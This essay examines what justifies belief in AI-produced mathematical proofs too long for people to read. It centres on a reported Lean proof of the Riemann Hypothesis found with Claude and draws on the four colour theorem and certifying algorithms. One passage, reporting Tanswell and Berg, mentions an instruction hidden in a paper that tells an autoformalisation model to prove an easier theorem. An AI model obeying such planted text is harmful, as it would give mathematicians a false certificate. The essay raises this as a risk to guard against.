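# Explaining and Justifying AI Outputs When the Proof Is Too Long for People to Check

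## What it means to justify or to explain an AI's output

An AI system can now answer a mathematical question with a claim and a proof that a computer accepts but no person has read. In the best-known case, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of the prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and published about 17 million lines of computer code but no paper. *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that he did so because the printed proof would be far too long for any human to check.

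Programs that check Lean code accepted the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis within hours. Andrew Sutherland (2026) logged the runs he made at MIT in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. One program, nanoda, ran for 27 minutes and 42 seconds on 80 processor threads, and Sutherland recorded its result as "accepts". Justification concerns what a person may believe because of that result, and explanation concerns what remains to be understood afterwards. Everyday speech often mixes the two up.

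The proof is too long to check in the ordinary way, by reading it. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an online map of the code, gives a count of 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. At ten seconds a line, one person would need about 48,000 hours to read them all, or 24 years at 2,000 working hours a year. Ten seconds is enough to take in a line but hardly enough to check that it follows from others, which may be thousands of files away. At a minute a line, the job would take about 145 years. A thousand people reading at ten seconds a line could finish in 48 hours each, but each would have to rely on the other 999. The proof would still not be surveyable, which is the philosophers' word for a proof that people can go through and check as a whole.

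### Justification and three kinds of explanation

A justification is whatever gives a person good reason to believe that a claim is true. Whether something is a justification therefore depends on the person as well as the claim. A page of algebra may justify a theorem for a mathematician but not for her neighbour, who can't follow it. He may still have good reason to believe the theorem because she told him it was true. Justification also comes in degrees, and a person can have good reason to believe a claim that turns out to be false.

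An explanation is an account that lets a person understand something. An AI's output raises three things to understand: why the claim is true, how its proof works, and why the system produced it. A person can understand any one of these without understanding the others.

A picture can show someone why a claim is true before they read any formal argument. For example, adding up the odd numbers from 1 always gives a square (1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, and so on). If nine tiles are arranged in a three-by-three square, enlarging it to four by four takes a strip of seven more tiles along two of its sides. Each odd number is likewise the number of tiles needed to turn one square into the next.

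One way to prove that every whole number up to 1,000 is a sum of at most four squares is to list such a sum for each number, such as 7 = 4 + 1 + 1 + 1 or 23 = 9 + 9 + 4 + 1. Anyone can understand how this proof works, down to the last entry, but they won't learn from it why four squares are always enough.

An explanation of why a system produced an output may not explain why the output is true. Suppose a language model answers an exam question correctly because the question and its answer were in its training data. That fully explains why the model gave the answer, but it would explain a wrong answer equally well if the training data had contained a misprint.

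Mathematicians have traditionally expected a proof to provide both certainty and understanding. *The Purpose of Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026) separates the two by asking whether you would find a fully machine-checked proof of P ≠ NP satisfying if you could not understand it. P ≠ NP is the conjecture that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find. The blogger doubts that formalising a proof adds anything "besides certainty". But an AI's output may lack certainty, and in that case adding it is a substantial gain.

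### Justified or not, explained or not

Since a claim can have a justification, an explanation, both or neither, there are four situations to keep apart.

Fermat's Last Theorem has both a proof that specialists can study and one that a machine can check. Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in a 129-page paper in 1995, and specialists can study how his argument works. Anthropic has since used Claude to turn a proof of the theorem into 13 million lines of machine-checkable code, as TechRadar reported in *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude*. Those lines are about as unreadable as Alpöge's, but here mathematicians already had a readable argument.

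The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that Alpöge released justified the result but explained very little. One day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the checking software and its library, declared "full confidence" in the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In the same statement, they looked forward to work that would "help explain the new ideas in this proof".

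People are most easily misled when they get an explanation without a justification. For example, a chatbot might try to explain why n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n. The claim holds for n = 0 to 39 but fails at n = 40, where the expression equals 1,681, or 41 × 41. The chatbot might say that when the values are divided by any prime below 41, the remainders repeat in a cycle that never includes zero, so none of those primes divides any value. This is correct, but the chatbot would be wrong to conclude that a number with no such small divisors must be prime. Strictly, nobody can explain why a false claim is true, but this argument has the form of an explanation and probably gives the listener the same feeling of having understood.

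A true claim can also come with a bad argument. In 2018 the mathematician Michael Atiyah presented a 15-line argument for the Riemann Hypothesis, which concerns where the Riemann zeta function equals zero. A personal blog post, *Nice try but I am now 99% confident that Atiyah's proof of RH is wrong, hopeless* (2018), is a hasty source, but its main objection is easy to follow. On the blogger's reading, Atiyah used nothing special about the zeta function, so his argument would also rule out misplaced zeros in similar functions, and the blogger gave an example of a similar function that has them. Although Atiyah's argument was readable and its shortness made the fault quick to find, it gave nobody a reason to believe the hypothesis.

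Readable work by AI systems can fail in the same way. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026. Three of them were retracted over a sign error, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog Xena. None of the three came with a machine-checkable proof.

Finally, a claim may have neither a justification nor an explanation. If someone asks a chatbot whether 8,051 is prime, it may reply only "no". The reply is correct, but the person has little reason to believe it beyond the chatbot's general record, and doesn't know why it is true. Suppose the reply also includes the numbers 83 and 97. Anyone with a calculator can multiply them, get 8,051, and confirm the answer without trusting the chatbot. The two factors are a certificate, which is data that comes with an output and lets a simple program check it. They justify the answer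 regardless of how the chatbot found them, but they don't explain how it found them.

### A formal proof in two lines

Most mathematical claims have no certificate as simple as a pair of factors. A formal proof can take its place. This is a proof in a formal language, so that a program can check each step against fixed rules. A proof assistant is software in which people, or AI systems, write and check formal proofs. Lean, the one that Alpöge used, is a proof assistant, and Mathlib is its shared library of definitions and theorems. Here is a complete theorem in Lean:

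```
theorem sum_swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := by
  exact Nat.add_comm a b
```

Piece by piece, it reads as follows.

- `theorem` marks the start of a claim that comes with a proof.
- `sum_swap` is a name, which the writer is free to choose.
- `(a b : Nat)` introduces two arbitrary natural numbers, `a` and `b`. In Lean the natural numbers include zero.
- The colon after the bracket means that the claim comes next.
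- `a + b = b + a` is the claim: the order of addition makes no difference.
- `:=` separates the claim from its proof, and `by` tells Lean to expect commands that build the proof.
- `exact` means that what follows is the whole proof.
- `Nat.add_comm a b` is an older theorem from Lean's library, to the same effect, applied to `a` and `b`.

The formal statement is everything in the first line between the name and `:=`. It is the claim as written in the formal language, and it is what a checker certifies. If the statement were changed to claim `a + b = a`, which is false for most numbers, Lean would still accept it as well-formed but would reject any attempt to prove it. Mathematicians use "theorem" both for the statement alone and for the statement with its proof, and Buzzard on Xena warns readers of AI-generated code to keep the two apart.

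Lean's kernel is the small part of the proof assistant that determines whether a formal proof is valid. A much larger layer of software translates what the user typed into a minimal language, and the kernel checks the result step by step. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in their lecture notes *Lean*, describe this design as "a small trusted kernel checking untrusted proof terms". The word "untrusted" matters for AI because the kernel applies the same rules whether the proof comes from a careful professor or from a language model that guesses.

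Kernels are programs and can contain bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Joachim Breitner (2026), who wrote one of the programs that checked Alpöge's proof, therefore recommends running several checkers written by different people, in the hope that they won't share a bug. Slides from Lean (2026) list kernels written in C++, Rust and Lean itself.

Strictly, the lines that people type are only a compressed version of the formal proof. *What is a formal proof?*, from Mathematics and Computation, reserves the term for the complete derivation, with every elementary step, and treats the stored text as instructions for rebuilding it. The second line of `sum_swap` is a small example, since it cites an older theorem whose proof contains the actual work. Someone who spent 24 years reading the 17 million lines of Alpöge's code for the Riemann Hypothesis would therefore have read the instructions, not the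 complete derivation. Sutherland offers the proof in an expanded form that kernels can process. It fills about 61.6 billion bytes, including the necessary parts of Mathlib, or some 3,500 bytes for every line of Alpöge's code. Even this form leaves some routine calculation to the checkers.

### Why an audit can fail

In an audit, people check the steps that support an output. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es correcta sin entenderla* likens Lean's kernel to an auditor who confirms that a company's books balance without knowing its business. The comparison suits the kernel, but a kernel run is a machine check, and it is useful to reserve the word "audit" for checks by people. Audits fail when the steps are too long or too difficult to check, or when outsiders can't access them.

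Proof length was already a problem before AI. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. According to Xataka, twelve referees spent four years checking it and would say only that they were "99% sure" it was correct.

A proof of ordinary length can also be too difficult for people to check. In 2020, the Fields Medalist Peter Scholze turned to people who formalise mathematics because no one else knew the area well enough to vouch for his argument, as Spektrum reported in *Beweisprüfer und KI*. Half a year later, they told him it was correct.

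Alpöge's proof has both problems, and a later version helps to separate them. On 25 November 2026 his colleague Luke Sernau released a rewrite of about 76,000 lines of code. Reading it at ten seconds a line would take 211 hours, or between five and six weeks full-time. Length alone no longer prevents an audit, but ITHome, in *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*, reported that no mathematician had read the new version through and that no paper accompanied it. The report appeared almost immediately after the release, so it is weak evidence of how hard the proof will be to read.

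Lack of access is a different obstacle. If a bank keeps its loan software secret, a rejected applicant may be able to follow the reasoning but never get to see it. Access can also be partial. Anyone can download Sernau's proof and study its steps, but when people asked how he and Claude had shortened it, he said he regretted that he could not reveal much about the method, according to ITHome. Readers can therefore look for an explanation of how the proof works, but much of the explanation of how it was produced stays inside the company.

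The obstacles call for different remedies. If a proof is too long, more readers or a shorter proof can help. If it is too difficult, extra readers help little unless they first learn the subject. If readers can't see the steps, only whoever holds them can fix that.

### What people rely on instead

When an audit fails, people fall back on a machine check, on a summary, or on provenance.

A machine can check long proofs and, as Scholze's case shows, difficult ones. The check needs a formal statement and the complete certificate, so it can't be used for a secret loan decision. Where it applies, it can give a very strong justification for the formal statement as written, but it provides none of the three kinds of explanation.

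A summary is one way to try to explain a long proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide to the proof, written with the help of three AI systems and posted online two days after the announcement. The guide derives the Riemann Hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen hypotheses. Rubinstein states openly that it proves none of the thirteen outright. A reader can learn a good deal from the guide about how the proof works, but someone who had only the guide would not have adequate justification for the Riemann Hypothesis. Rubinstein also ran his own machine checks.

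An output's provenance is the system, people and process that produced it. Outsiders often have nothing else to go on, and its worth depends on how well the source knows the matter and how serious he is. In his announcement, Alpöge mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages, and newspapers repeated the number. He later said it had been a joke, according to Business Standard in *Riemann puzzle*. Those who repeated the number had the best possible source, the author himself, but no document whose pages they could count. Anyone could, however, download the 17 million lines of code and count them.

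## Must a proof be readable to justify belief?

Mathematicians faced an unreadable proof long before AI systems wrote any. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four colour theorem with the help of a computer. According to the theorem, four colours are always enough to colour a map so that no two countries with a common border have the same colour, though countries that touch only at a point may match. Philosophers have argued ever since about whether such a proof justifies belief in the theorem and, if so, whether it does so in the same way as a proof that people can read.

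Readability did little to guard against error in the case of the four-colour problem, which Francis Guthrie raised in 1852. In 1879 the barrister Alfred Kempe published a proof that any specialist could follow, but eleven years passed before Percy Heawood pointed out that it was wrong.

### What the computer did and why people could not check it

Appel and Haken kept Kempe's plan, a proof by contradiction. Suppose some maps need five colours, and pick one with as few countries as possible. Kempe showed that it is enough to consider maps in which three borders meet at every corner. Let such a map have N corners, E borders and F countries, counting the surrounding sea as a country. Euler's formula gives N − E + F = 2. Each corner has three borders and each border has two ends, so 3N = 2E. Combining the two equations gives E = 3F − 6. Since each border belongs to two countries, the average country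 has 2E/F = 6 − 12/F borders. That is less than six, so at least one country has five neighbours or fewer.

Suppose that this country has three neighbours. If we merge it with one of them, the map has one country fewer, so four colours are enough. When we restore the country, its three neighbours use at most three colours, which leaves a fourth for it. The original map therefore doesn't need five colours, which contradicts the assumption. Kempe also dealt correctly with two and four neighbours, but his argument for five failed.

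Appel and Haken replaced the case of five neighbours with a long list of larger arrangements of countries. The list had to be unavoidable, meaning that every map of the relevant kind contains at least one arrangement from it. Each arrangement also had to be reducible, meaning that it cannot occur in a smallest map that needs five colours. Such a map would therefore have to contain one of these arrangements, which is impossible, so no map needs five colours.

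Appel and Haken worked out the unavoidable list by hand, studying some 10,000 neighbourhoods of countries, and used computers to test whether arrangements were reducible. They report 1,200 hours of computing on three machines and 1,482 reductions in the final proof.

Tanswell and Berg (2025), in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, joke that 1,482 cases may not be beyond human patience, since the mobile game Candy Crush Saga has 17,495 levels. But each case is an arrangement of countries that can contain many smaller cases, because the program has to consider how to colour the ring of countries around it. For a ring of 14 countries, the largest that Appel and Haken needed, Gonthier puts the number at about 20 million in *Formal Proof*. At ten seconds a case, one person would need almost 28 working years to check one arrangement.

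The journal's referees therefore checked the unavoidable list from the authors' notes and used an independent program to check the reductions. In *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem*, Thomas wrote in 1998 that, as far as he knew, nobody had independently verified all of the work done by hand. The most thorough attempt was by a student, Ulrich Schmidt, who got through about 40 per cent of one part of it in the year he had for his master's thesis. Thomas and three colleagues had also tried, but soon gave up and devised their own proof, which used 633 arrangements and still needed a computer.

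Gonthier points out that running a program twice is weak evidence that it is correct, because the second run repeats any programming mistake. The referees' independent program was better evidence. To get stronger evidence still for the version with 633 arrangements, Gonthier set out in 2000 to prove part of the code correct using Coq, a proof assistant like Lean. This left open whether he had stated correctly what the code should do. He concluded that only a formal proof of the whole theorem would settle that, and he finished one in 2005. The central lemma is that whenever the reducibility test returns "true", the arrangement really is reducible, so Coq could prove each arrangement reducible by running the test on it. Nobody read the 20 million cases this time either, but people now had a proof that the test works.

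### Tymoczko's argument

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that Appel and Haken had changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. His argument depends on the old distinction between a priori and a posteriori knowledge. People know something a priori if their reasons do not depend on evidence from experience, as when they work out that no even number above 2 is prime, and a posteriori if their reasons do, as when they read a thermometer. Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, reconstruct the argument roughly as follows.

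1. A mathematical proof is convincing, surveyable and formalisable.
2. The proof of the four colour theorem is convincing and formalisable, but nobody can survey it.
3. A computer run fills the gap, and people trust the run because of what experience has taught them about machines and programs. It is therefore a kind of experiment.
4. So people know the theorem a posteriori, and mathematics is open to the sort of error that experiments are open to.

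Tymoczko used "formalisable" to mean that someone could in principle turn the argument into a formal proof. Gonthier's work later confirmed this for the shorter proof. Tymoczko complained that "no mathematician has seen a proof" of the theorem, and that anyone who calls it a theorem is using the word in a new sense. He did not say that the theorem was doubtful.

The first premise is too strict if it means that one person must be able to go through the whole proof. Tanswell and Berg give the example of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the building blocks of symmetry. Its proof runs to thousands of pages by many authors, and no individual can survey it. The mathematicians involved believe that it contains many errors, but expect that experts could fix them all without substantial new mathematics. Most of their colleagues accept the theorem anyway. Surveyability also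 seems to have mattered more to some generations than to others. Secco and Pereira recount Appel's memory of a 1977 lecture at Berkeley on the proof of the four-color theorem. Listeners over forty could not believe that a proof by computer was correct, while those under forty could not believe that a proof with 700 pages of hand calculation was correct.

Tymoczko also used "survey" loosely, sometimes to mean taking in a proof as a whole and sometimes to mean checking every step. Secco and Pereira separate these meanings with a distinction from the philosopher O. Bradley Bassler. A proof is locally surveyable if people can check each step, and globally surveyable if they can grasp why the steps are enough to prove the theorem. Appel and Haken's proof is not locally surveyable, but people can easily see, without testing any arrangements, why an unavoidable list of reducible ones would prove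 the theorem.

Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis was harder to assess than the proof of the four colour theorem, because at first people could neither check its steps by hand nor read an outline of its plan. The four colour theorem is therefore a mild precedent for what AI systems now produce.

### Three replies from 1980

Paul Teller thought that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. He argued that a good mathematician's proof is still a proof in the ordinary sense when some readers cannot follow it, and so is a computer's proof that nobody can follow. This seems right about the word "proof", but it does not explain when a proof justifies belief. A correct proof on a disk that no person or program has ever examined is a proof by Teller's standard, yet it gives nobody a reason to believe the theorem. Tymoczko could give up his claim about the meaning of "proof"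 and still ask how people know that a computer's proof is correct.

Edward Swart, who had worked on reducible arrangements himself, denied that the computer had introduced anything different in kind. Secco and Pereira quote his description of a proof by exhaustion, in which one shows that the theorem holds if every case on some list has a certain property, writes out the list, and confirms the property for each case. The list may be short enough to check in one's head or so long that only a computer can do it. The table of sums of four squares up to 1,000 works this way, and extending it to a trillion would make it unreadable without changing its logic. Swart's point counts against the idea that long proofs are a different kind of proof. But in the longest of these proofs a machine has checked the cases instead of a person, and Tymoczko's third premise is about that difference.

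Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker accepted the third premise but denied that it described anything new. They argued that a mathematician who fills a page with calculations also relies on evidence that she has calculated correctly, so much of mathematics was already partly empirical. The four colour theorem would then be an extreme case of something common in mathematics. Their reply is consistent, but it defends the theorem's standing by lowering the standing of every other result that people have established by long calculation.

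The dispute over a priori knowledge concerns where the justification comes from, not how strong it is, so a posteriori knowledge need not be uncertain. The logician Dag Prawitz, for example, agreed with Tymoczko that people know the four colour theorem only a posteriori, but he also thought that a computer's report of having found a proof can deserve more trust than a person's.

### Knowing a theorem through a machine

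Appel answered critics that readers could study the algorithm, write their own program and run it. They could survey what the machine was doing, though not all of its work. In 1998 the philosopher Tyler Burge used a similar idea to argue that people can know the four colour theorem a priori. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (Duede and Davey, 2024) sets out and defends this argument.

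Burge starts with a mathematician who, halfway through a proof, remembers proving a lemma that morning and uses it. She relies on the reasoning she remembers, not on an argument that her memory is usually reliable and the lemma is therefore probably true. If she relied on that argument, her paper would need to include evidence about her memory. Burge calls memory a resource for reason and holds that people may believe what they get from such a resource unless they have grounds for doubt. He takes a similar view of what other people tell us, when we understand them and have no reason to distrust them.

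According to a review of Burge's essay collection *Cognition through Understanding*, he calls this kind of good reason "entitlement", and a person can have it without being able to cite reasons for the belief. He reserves "justification" for cases in which the person can cite them. Both are justifications in the ordinary sense of a good reason to believe.

Duede and Davey next treat Appel and Haken's computer as a resource for reason as well. The program did what Appel and Haken would have done with enough time, and at any moment they could in principle have said which arrangement it was examining and how. Duede and Davey call such a process "mathematically transparent". (They describe the program as looking for four-colourings of 1,834 graphs. It was actually testing reducibility, but their argument does not depend on this detail.) Appel and Haken were therefore entitled to accept the result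 without first arguing that computers are reliable, though they would have lost that entitlement if they had learned of a malfunction. The tests they ran beforehand showed that the machine could do their reasoning for them, but were not part of that reasoning.

Burge contrasts the computer with a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody can understand. If the genius has been right often enough, people have good inductive grounds to believe her next claim, but they lack the a priori entitlement because they cannot see her reasoning as an extension of their own.

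The easiest part of the argument to challenge is its requirement that people have no reason to doubt the machine. Tanswell and Berg recall that early Pentium processors got certain divisions wrong, which Thomas Nicely discovered only when errors turned up in his work on prime numbers. Bugs in large programs are so common that anyone who knows about software has some reason to doubt an untested one. To remove the doubt, people point to tests and to independent programs that gave the same result, and this is evidence from experience. Burge could reply that evidence can restore trust in a resource without becoming the ground of the belief. For example, a mathematician recovering from concussion might test her memory before relying on it, but her ground for believing a lemma would still be the proof she remembered. People who agree on every fact about the computer could still disagree about this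 reply.

### Opaque systems and transparent checkers

Modern AI systems are more like the genius than like Appel and Haken's program. Duede and Davey imagine a neural network that learns from examples to tell whether a graph is four-colourable. It has never made a mistake, and it now classifies all the graphs that matter for the theorem as four-colourable. Nobody can explain how it arrives at its classifications, so the mathematician who trained it has strong inductive evidence for the theorem but no a priori knowledge of it. In their view, the same limitation applies when a language model asserts without proof that a theorem is true.

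The limitation disappears if people can check the output. In one of their examples, researchers used a language model to write programs that search for cap sets, collections of points that avoid a certain pattern. The search found one with 512 points in eight dimensions, where the previous record was 496. Mathematicians checked the 512 points themselves, so the opacity of the search no longer mattered.

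Duede and Davey then extend the argument to proofs that nobody can check by hand. Suppose an AI system produces a formal proof and people write a program to check it. The checker is transparent because its programmers could say at any moment which inference it is checking and which rule it is applying. If it finds no error, they learn a priori that a correct proof exists, and hence that the theorem is true. Their knowledge rests on the checker, whose workings they understand, so they don't need to understand the AI system or the proof.

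If this is right, people can know the Riemann Hypothesis a priori from a checker's verdict on Alpöge's code. That depends on the actual checkers being as transparent as the imagined one, and on the formal statement matching what mathematicians mean by the Riemann Hypothesis. Paulson (2023), in *The concept of proof within the context of machine mathematics*, lists both the program and the encoding of the statement, along with the axioms and the hardware, among the things mathematicians have to trust when they cannot survey a proof.

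The conclusion also depends on Burge, and people who build formal proofs do not always talk as he does. Gonthier writes that one can establish "empirically" that a proof checker is valid, because it runs on many different inputs. A follower of Tymoczko would agree and call the check an experiment, though a much better one than in 1976, because the program that people have to trust is now small and they have tried it on many other theorems.

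### The case against AI proofs as mathematical justification

Tanswell and Berg reject Duede and Davey's optimism and deny that proofs from large language models can ever give "proper" mathematical justification. They allow that such proofs, like an expert's word, can give people good reason to believe a theorem, but they think mathematics has a higher standard that reliability alone cannot meet. Their example is the Miller–Rabin test, which can show that a number is prime with as small a chance of error as anyone likes. Mathematicians do not count the result as a proof, even though a long traditional proof may be more likely to contain a mistake.

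One of Tanswell and Berg's arguments is that a language model learns from a finite number of examples, which many different patterns would fit. They imagine a model whose version of addition gives 2 + 2 = 4 everywhere except on the 1,389th line of a proof, where it gives 5. No record of past success could rule this out. People also learn from finitely many examples, but they share a biology and a culture, and long experience shows that they seldom diverge in this way. They cite erratic behaviour in GPT-4 and earlier models as evidence that the danger is real. Those models are now old, but the argument is meant to hold however reliable the systems become.

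In their view, having people check the proofs does not solve the problem, because it turns the checker into what the writer Cory Doctorow calls a "reverse centaur", a person who watches for mistakes while the machine does the creative work. People do this badly when mistakes are rare. If the three retracted papers were the only faulty ones among OpenAI's 722, a referee would have had to read about 240 sound papers for each faulty one without losing concentration. Referees also know where human authors tend to make mistakes, but a language model can make one in a passage that any competent mathematician would get right.

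They then consider computer verification and reject that too. In the process they have in mind, one AI system translates an ordinary proof into a formal language (autoformalisation) and a checker examines the translation. A rejection may mean that the translator spoiled a good proof. Acceptance is better evidence, because few botched translations would pass, but the translator may have proved something trivial instead, slipped in an extra axiom or argued in a circle. An author might even hide an instruction in a paper telling the translator to output a formal proof of an easier theorem. Somebody could rule all this out by reading the formal proof, but that person would be a reverse centaur again.

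These are good objections to trusting a translation, but they are much weaker when the AI system writes the formal proof itself and people have already settled the formal statement of the theorem. If the system wrote on line 1,389 that 2 + 2 = 5, the checker would reject the proof. Tanswell and Berg's examples of bad translations do not answer the point they quote from the computer scientist Talia Ringer, that a model's unreliability does not matter when it writes formal proofs of theorems "we have already stated".

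Their remaining objection is that a checker's verdict is at best probabilistic, as it was for the four colour theorem. This is Tymoczko's third premise again, and it applies to every proof that depends on a computer, whether a person or an AI wrote it. They also concede in a footnote that the possibility of error alone cannot disqualify a justification, since nothing would then qualify. Their case is strong against relying on readable AI proofs and AI translations, but weaker against formal proofs that a checker has accepted.

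### Belief as a social process

All of these arguments concern what one person may believe on the strength of a proof. In 1979 the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that this leaves out how mathematicians become confident in a theorem. Colleagues read the proof, explain it to each other, look for mistakes, find simpler versions and use the result in their own work, and a theorem deserves belief if it survives this process. The three were criticizing program verification, in which people try to prove formally that software meets its specification. Such proofs are so long and tedious that nobody would want to read, teach or reuse them, so this process would never start.

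The philosopher James Fetzer replied in 1988 that a proof's validity does not depend on whether people accept it. A community can accept an invalid proof, as mathematicians did with Kempe's for eleven years, or ignore a valid one. Fetzer was just as sceptical about program verification, but for a different reason. Logic can establish facts about an algorithm, but a running program is a physical process, and only experience can show that a machine behaves as its designers intended. Since a proof checker is also a running program, this argument supports Tymoczko's view of computer proofs.

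Lipton later wrote in *The Four Color Theorem* (Lipton, 2009) that he tends to believe Appel and Haken's proof is correct, though not from "any first hand knowledge". His reasons are that he knows Appel's son, who helped with the programming, and admires Haken's modesty. "Someone like that deserves to be right," he adds. These reasons are social, but they involve none of the scrutiny that was supposed to make the social process worth trusting.

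The AI proof of the Riemann Hypothesis did set off a social process, although hardly anyone took part by reading it. Those who ran checkers, wrote the guide or shortened the code were mostly testing the certificate or making it more manageable. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis did not foresee that people might take such an interest in a formal proof they hadn't read. But they could still say that a theorem earns part of its credibility when others use the ideas in its proof, which requires understanding those ideas. Paulson wrote in 2023 that if automation ever found truly deep proofs, people would have to insist on intelligible ones. He was asking for an explanation of how a proof works, which people may want even when they already have strong justification for believing the theorem.

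### What each position implies for a correct proof that nobody has read

These writers' arguments have fairly clear consequences for a 17-million-line proof by an AI system, though none of them was discussing one. The table assumes that the proof is correct and that its formal statement is the intended one.

| Position | Is the unread text a proof? | What do people gain when a checker accepts it? |
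|---|---|---|
| Tymoczko | Only in a new sense of "proof" | Knowledge from experience, as after a good experiment |
| Teller | Yes, in the usual sense | Reason to think that the proof is correct |
| Swart | Yes, if it differs from shorter proofs only in size | Confirmation of cases that people could not work through |
| Detlefsen and Luker | Yes | Partly empirical knowledge, as from any long calculation |
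| Burge, with Duede and Davey | Yes | A priori knowledge, if the checker is transparent and nobody has reason to doubt it |
| Tanswell and Berg | Correctness alone does not decide it | Possibly very strong justification, but not the properly mathematical kind |
| De Millo, Lipton and Perlis | It has yet to earn that standing | Little, until other mathematicians work with the proof |
| Fetzer | Yes, if it is valid | Evidence that depends on how a physical machine behaved |

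Most of these positions allow a mathematician to believe the theorem after a successful check, but they would be harder to reconcile if the result were unwelcome. Tymoczko imagined a supercomputer that reports a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, with a proof too complex for anyone to understand. He would have people weigh the report as they would a startling measurement, whereas Burge's view implies that they would not be entitled to believe it until they had dealt with their very strong reasons for doubt. In practice, people following either view would look for a bug and run other checkers. The Riemann Hypothesis was an easier case because most mathematicians already expected it to be true, but that expectation would also have made them less inclined to look for a bug that favoured it.

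## How a machine check can justify a proof nobody has read

Philosophers disagree about what kind of knowledge a checker gives, but the strength of the justification depends on how the checker works and how it can fail. The idea behind Lean's kernel applies more widely. People don't have to trust the system that found an answer if a much simpler program can check it. De Moura (2025), who created Lean, wrote in the slides for a talk, "We don't need to trust our automation". Users don't have to trust Lean's own checker either, since they can export a proof and run someone else's checker on it or write their own.

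### Certifying algorithms

A certifying algorithm is a program that returns a certificate with every answer. A separate checker takes the question, the answer and the certificate, and confirms that the answer is right. Ross McConnell, Kurt Mehlhorn, Stefan Näher and Pascal Schweitzer set out the general theory in *Certifying Algorithms* (2011).

Suppose a program reports that the greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462 is 21. Two divisions confirm that 21 divides both numbers, but a larger number might divide them too. A certifying version of the program also returns the numbers 7 and 3, which satisfy 7 × 462 − 3 × 1,071 = 21. Any number that divides both 462 and 1,071 must also divide the left-hand side, so it must divide 21 and can't be larger than 21. The user can therefore confirm the answer with a little arithmetic, without looking at the program.

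For this to work, someone must prove once that a wrong answer can never have a valid certificate. In the example, the remark about the left-hand side is that proof. The checker must also be much simpler than the program that found the answer, or people would gain little by trusting the checker instead.

Mehlhorn and Näher wanted certificates because a program in their software library, LEDA, gave wrong answers. The program decided whether a network can be drawn on a page without any of its lines crossing. They replaced it with one that returns a crossing-free drawing when the answer is yes. When the answer is no, the new program identifies one of two patterns in the network that make such a drawing impossible.

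A certificate covers only the answer that comes with it, and the program may still get the next question wrong. If a check fails, the user learns that something is wrong but doesn't get the right answer. A faulty checker can also reject a good certificate, which is a nuisance, but the dangerous fault is accepting a bad one, because that can lead people to believe something false.

### The Boolean Pythagorean triples proof

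In 2016, ten years before the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek settled a simpler question with a much larger certificate. A Pythagorean triple is three whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, for which a² + b² = c². The mathematician Ronald Graham had offered 100 dollars to anyone who could say whether it is possible to colour every positive whole number red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. Heule, Kullmann and Marek proved that it is impossible. The numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be coloured this way, but adding 7,825 makes it impossible.

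The certificate for 7,824 is a short list of colours, and a simple program can check that every triple has both colours. The claim about 7,825 is much harder to certify because it rules out all of the roughly 3.6 × 10²³⁵⁵ possible colourings.

Heule and his colleagues turned the question into a logical formula, split it into about a million cases, and gave these to a SAT solver, a program that looks for a way to make such a formula true. It ran for about two days on 800 processor cores and found no colouring. A solver with a bug might also find none, so they had the solver record its reasoning as a long list of facts about colourings, each of which a checker could confirm from earlier ones.

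Suppose one step says that 3 and 4 can't both be red while 12 and 13 are both blue. To test this, the checker assumes that 3 and 4 are red and 12 and 13 are blue. Then 5 must be blue, because otherwise the triple 3, 4, 5 would be all red. But that makes the triple 5, 12, 13 all blue, which is a contradiction, so the checker accepts the step and can use it later. If the list of steps eventually reaches a contradiction that depends on no assumption, no valid colouring exists.

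Written out in full, the list took up almost 200 terabytes. A separate program checked and accepted it. The three researchers also published a compressed certificate of 68 gigabytes, from which anyone with about 30,000 hours of processor time could rebuild the full list and check it again. Later, Luís Cruz-Filipe, Joao Marques-Silva and Peter Schneider-Kamp used Coq to prove that the formula expressed Graham's question, and checked the list with a program they had proved correct.

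The triples proof is about 3,200 times larger than even the expanded form of the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. But the steps of the triples proof are all of the same simple kind, so one short program can check them. A proof in modern number theory needs a checker that can handle functions, infinite sets and thousands of definitions built on top of each other, which makes the checker larger and more likely to contain a mistake.

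### What Alpöge published

Alpöge announced the proof in a four-page note on his website. thezvi, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes much of it, including his statement that he and Claude had "formalized the arguments without assumptions". The note also gives a timeline from 6 October to 16 November 2026 and sketches the main idea, which adapts Sergei Stepanov's method for a similar problem about curves. Alpöge admitted that he was presenting "a complete argument before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics", as Mint (2026) reported. He didn't publish the written version, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

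The note gave mathematicians little to check. Ordinarily, they would have reason to stop reading a claimed proof if its author said he didn't fully understand it. A machine check makes the author's understanding irrelevant to whether the proof is valid.

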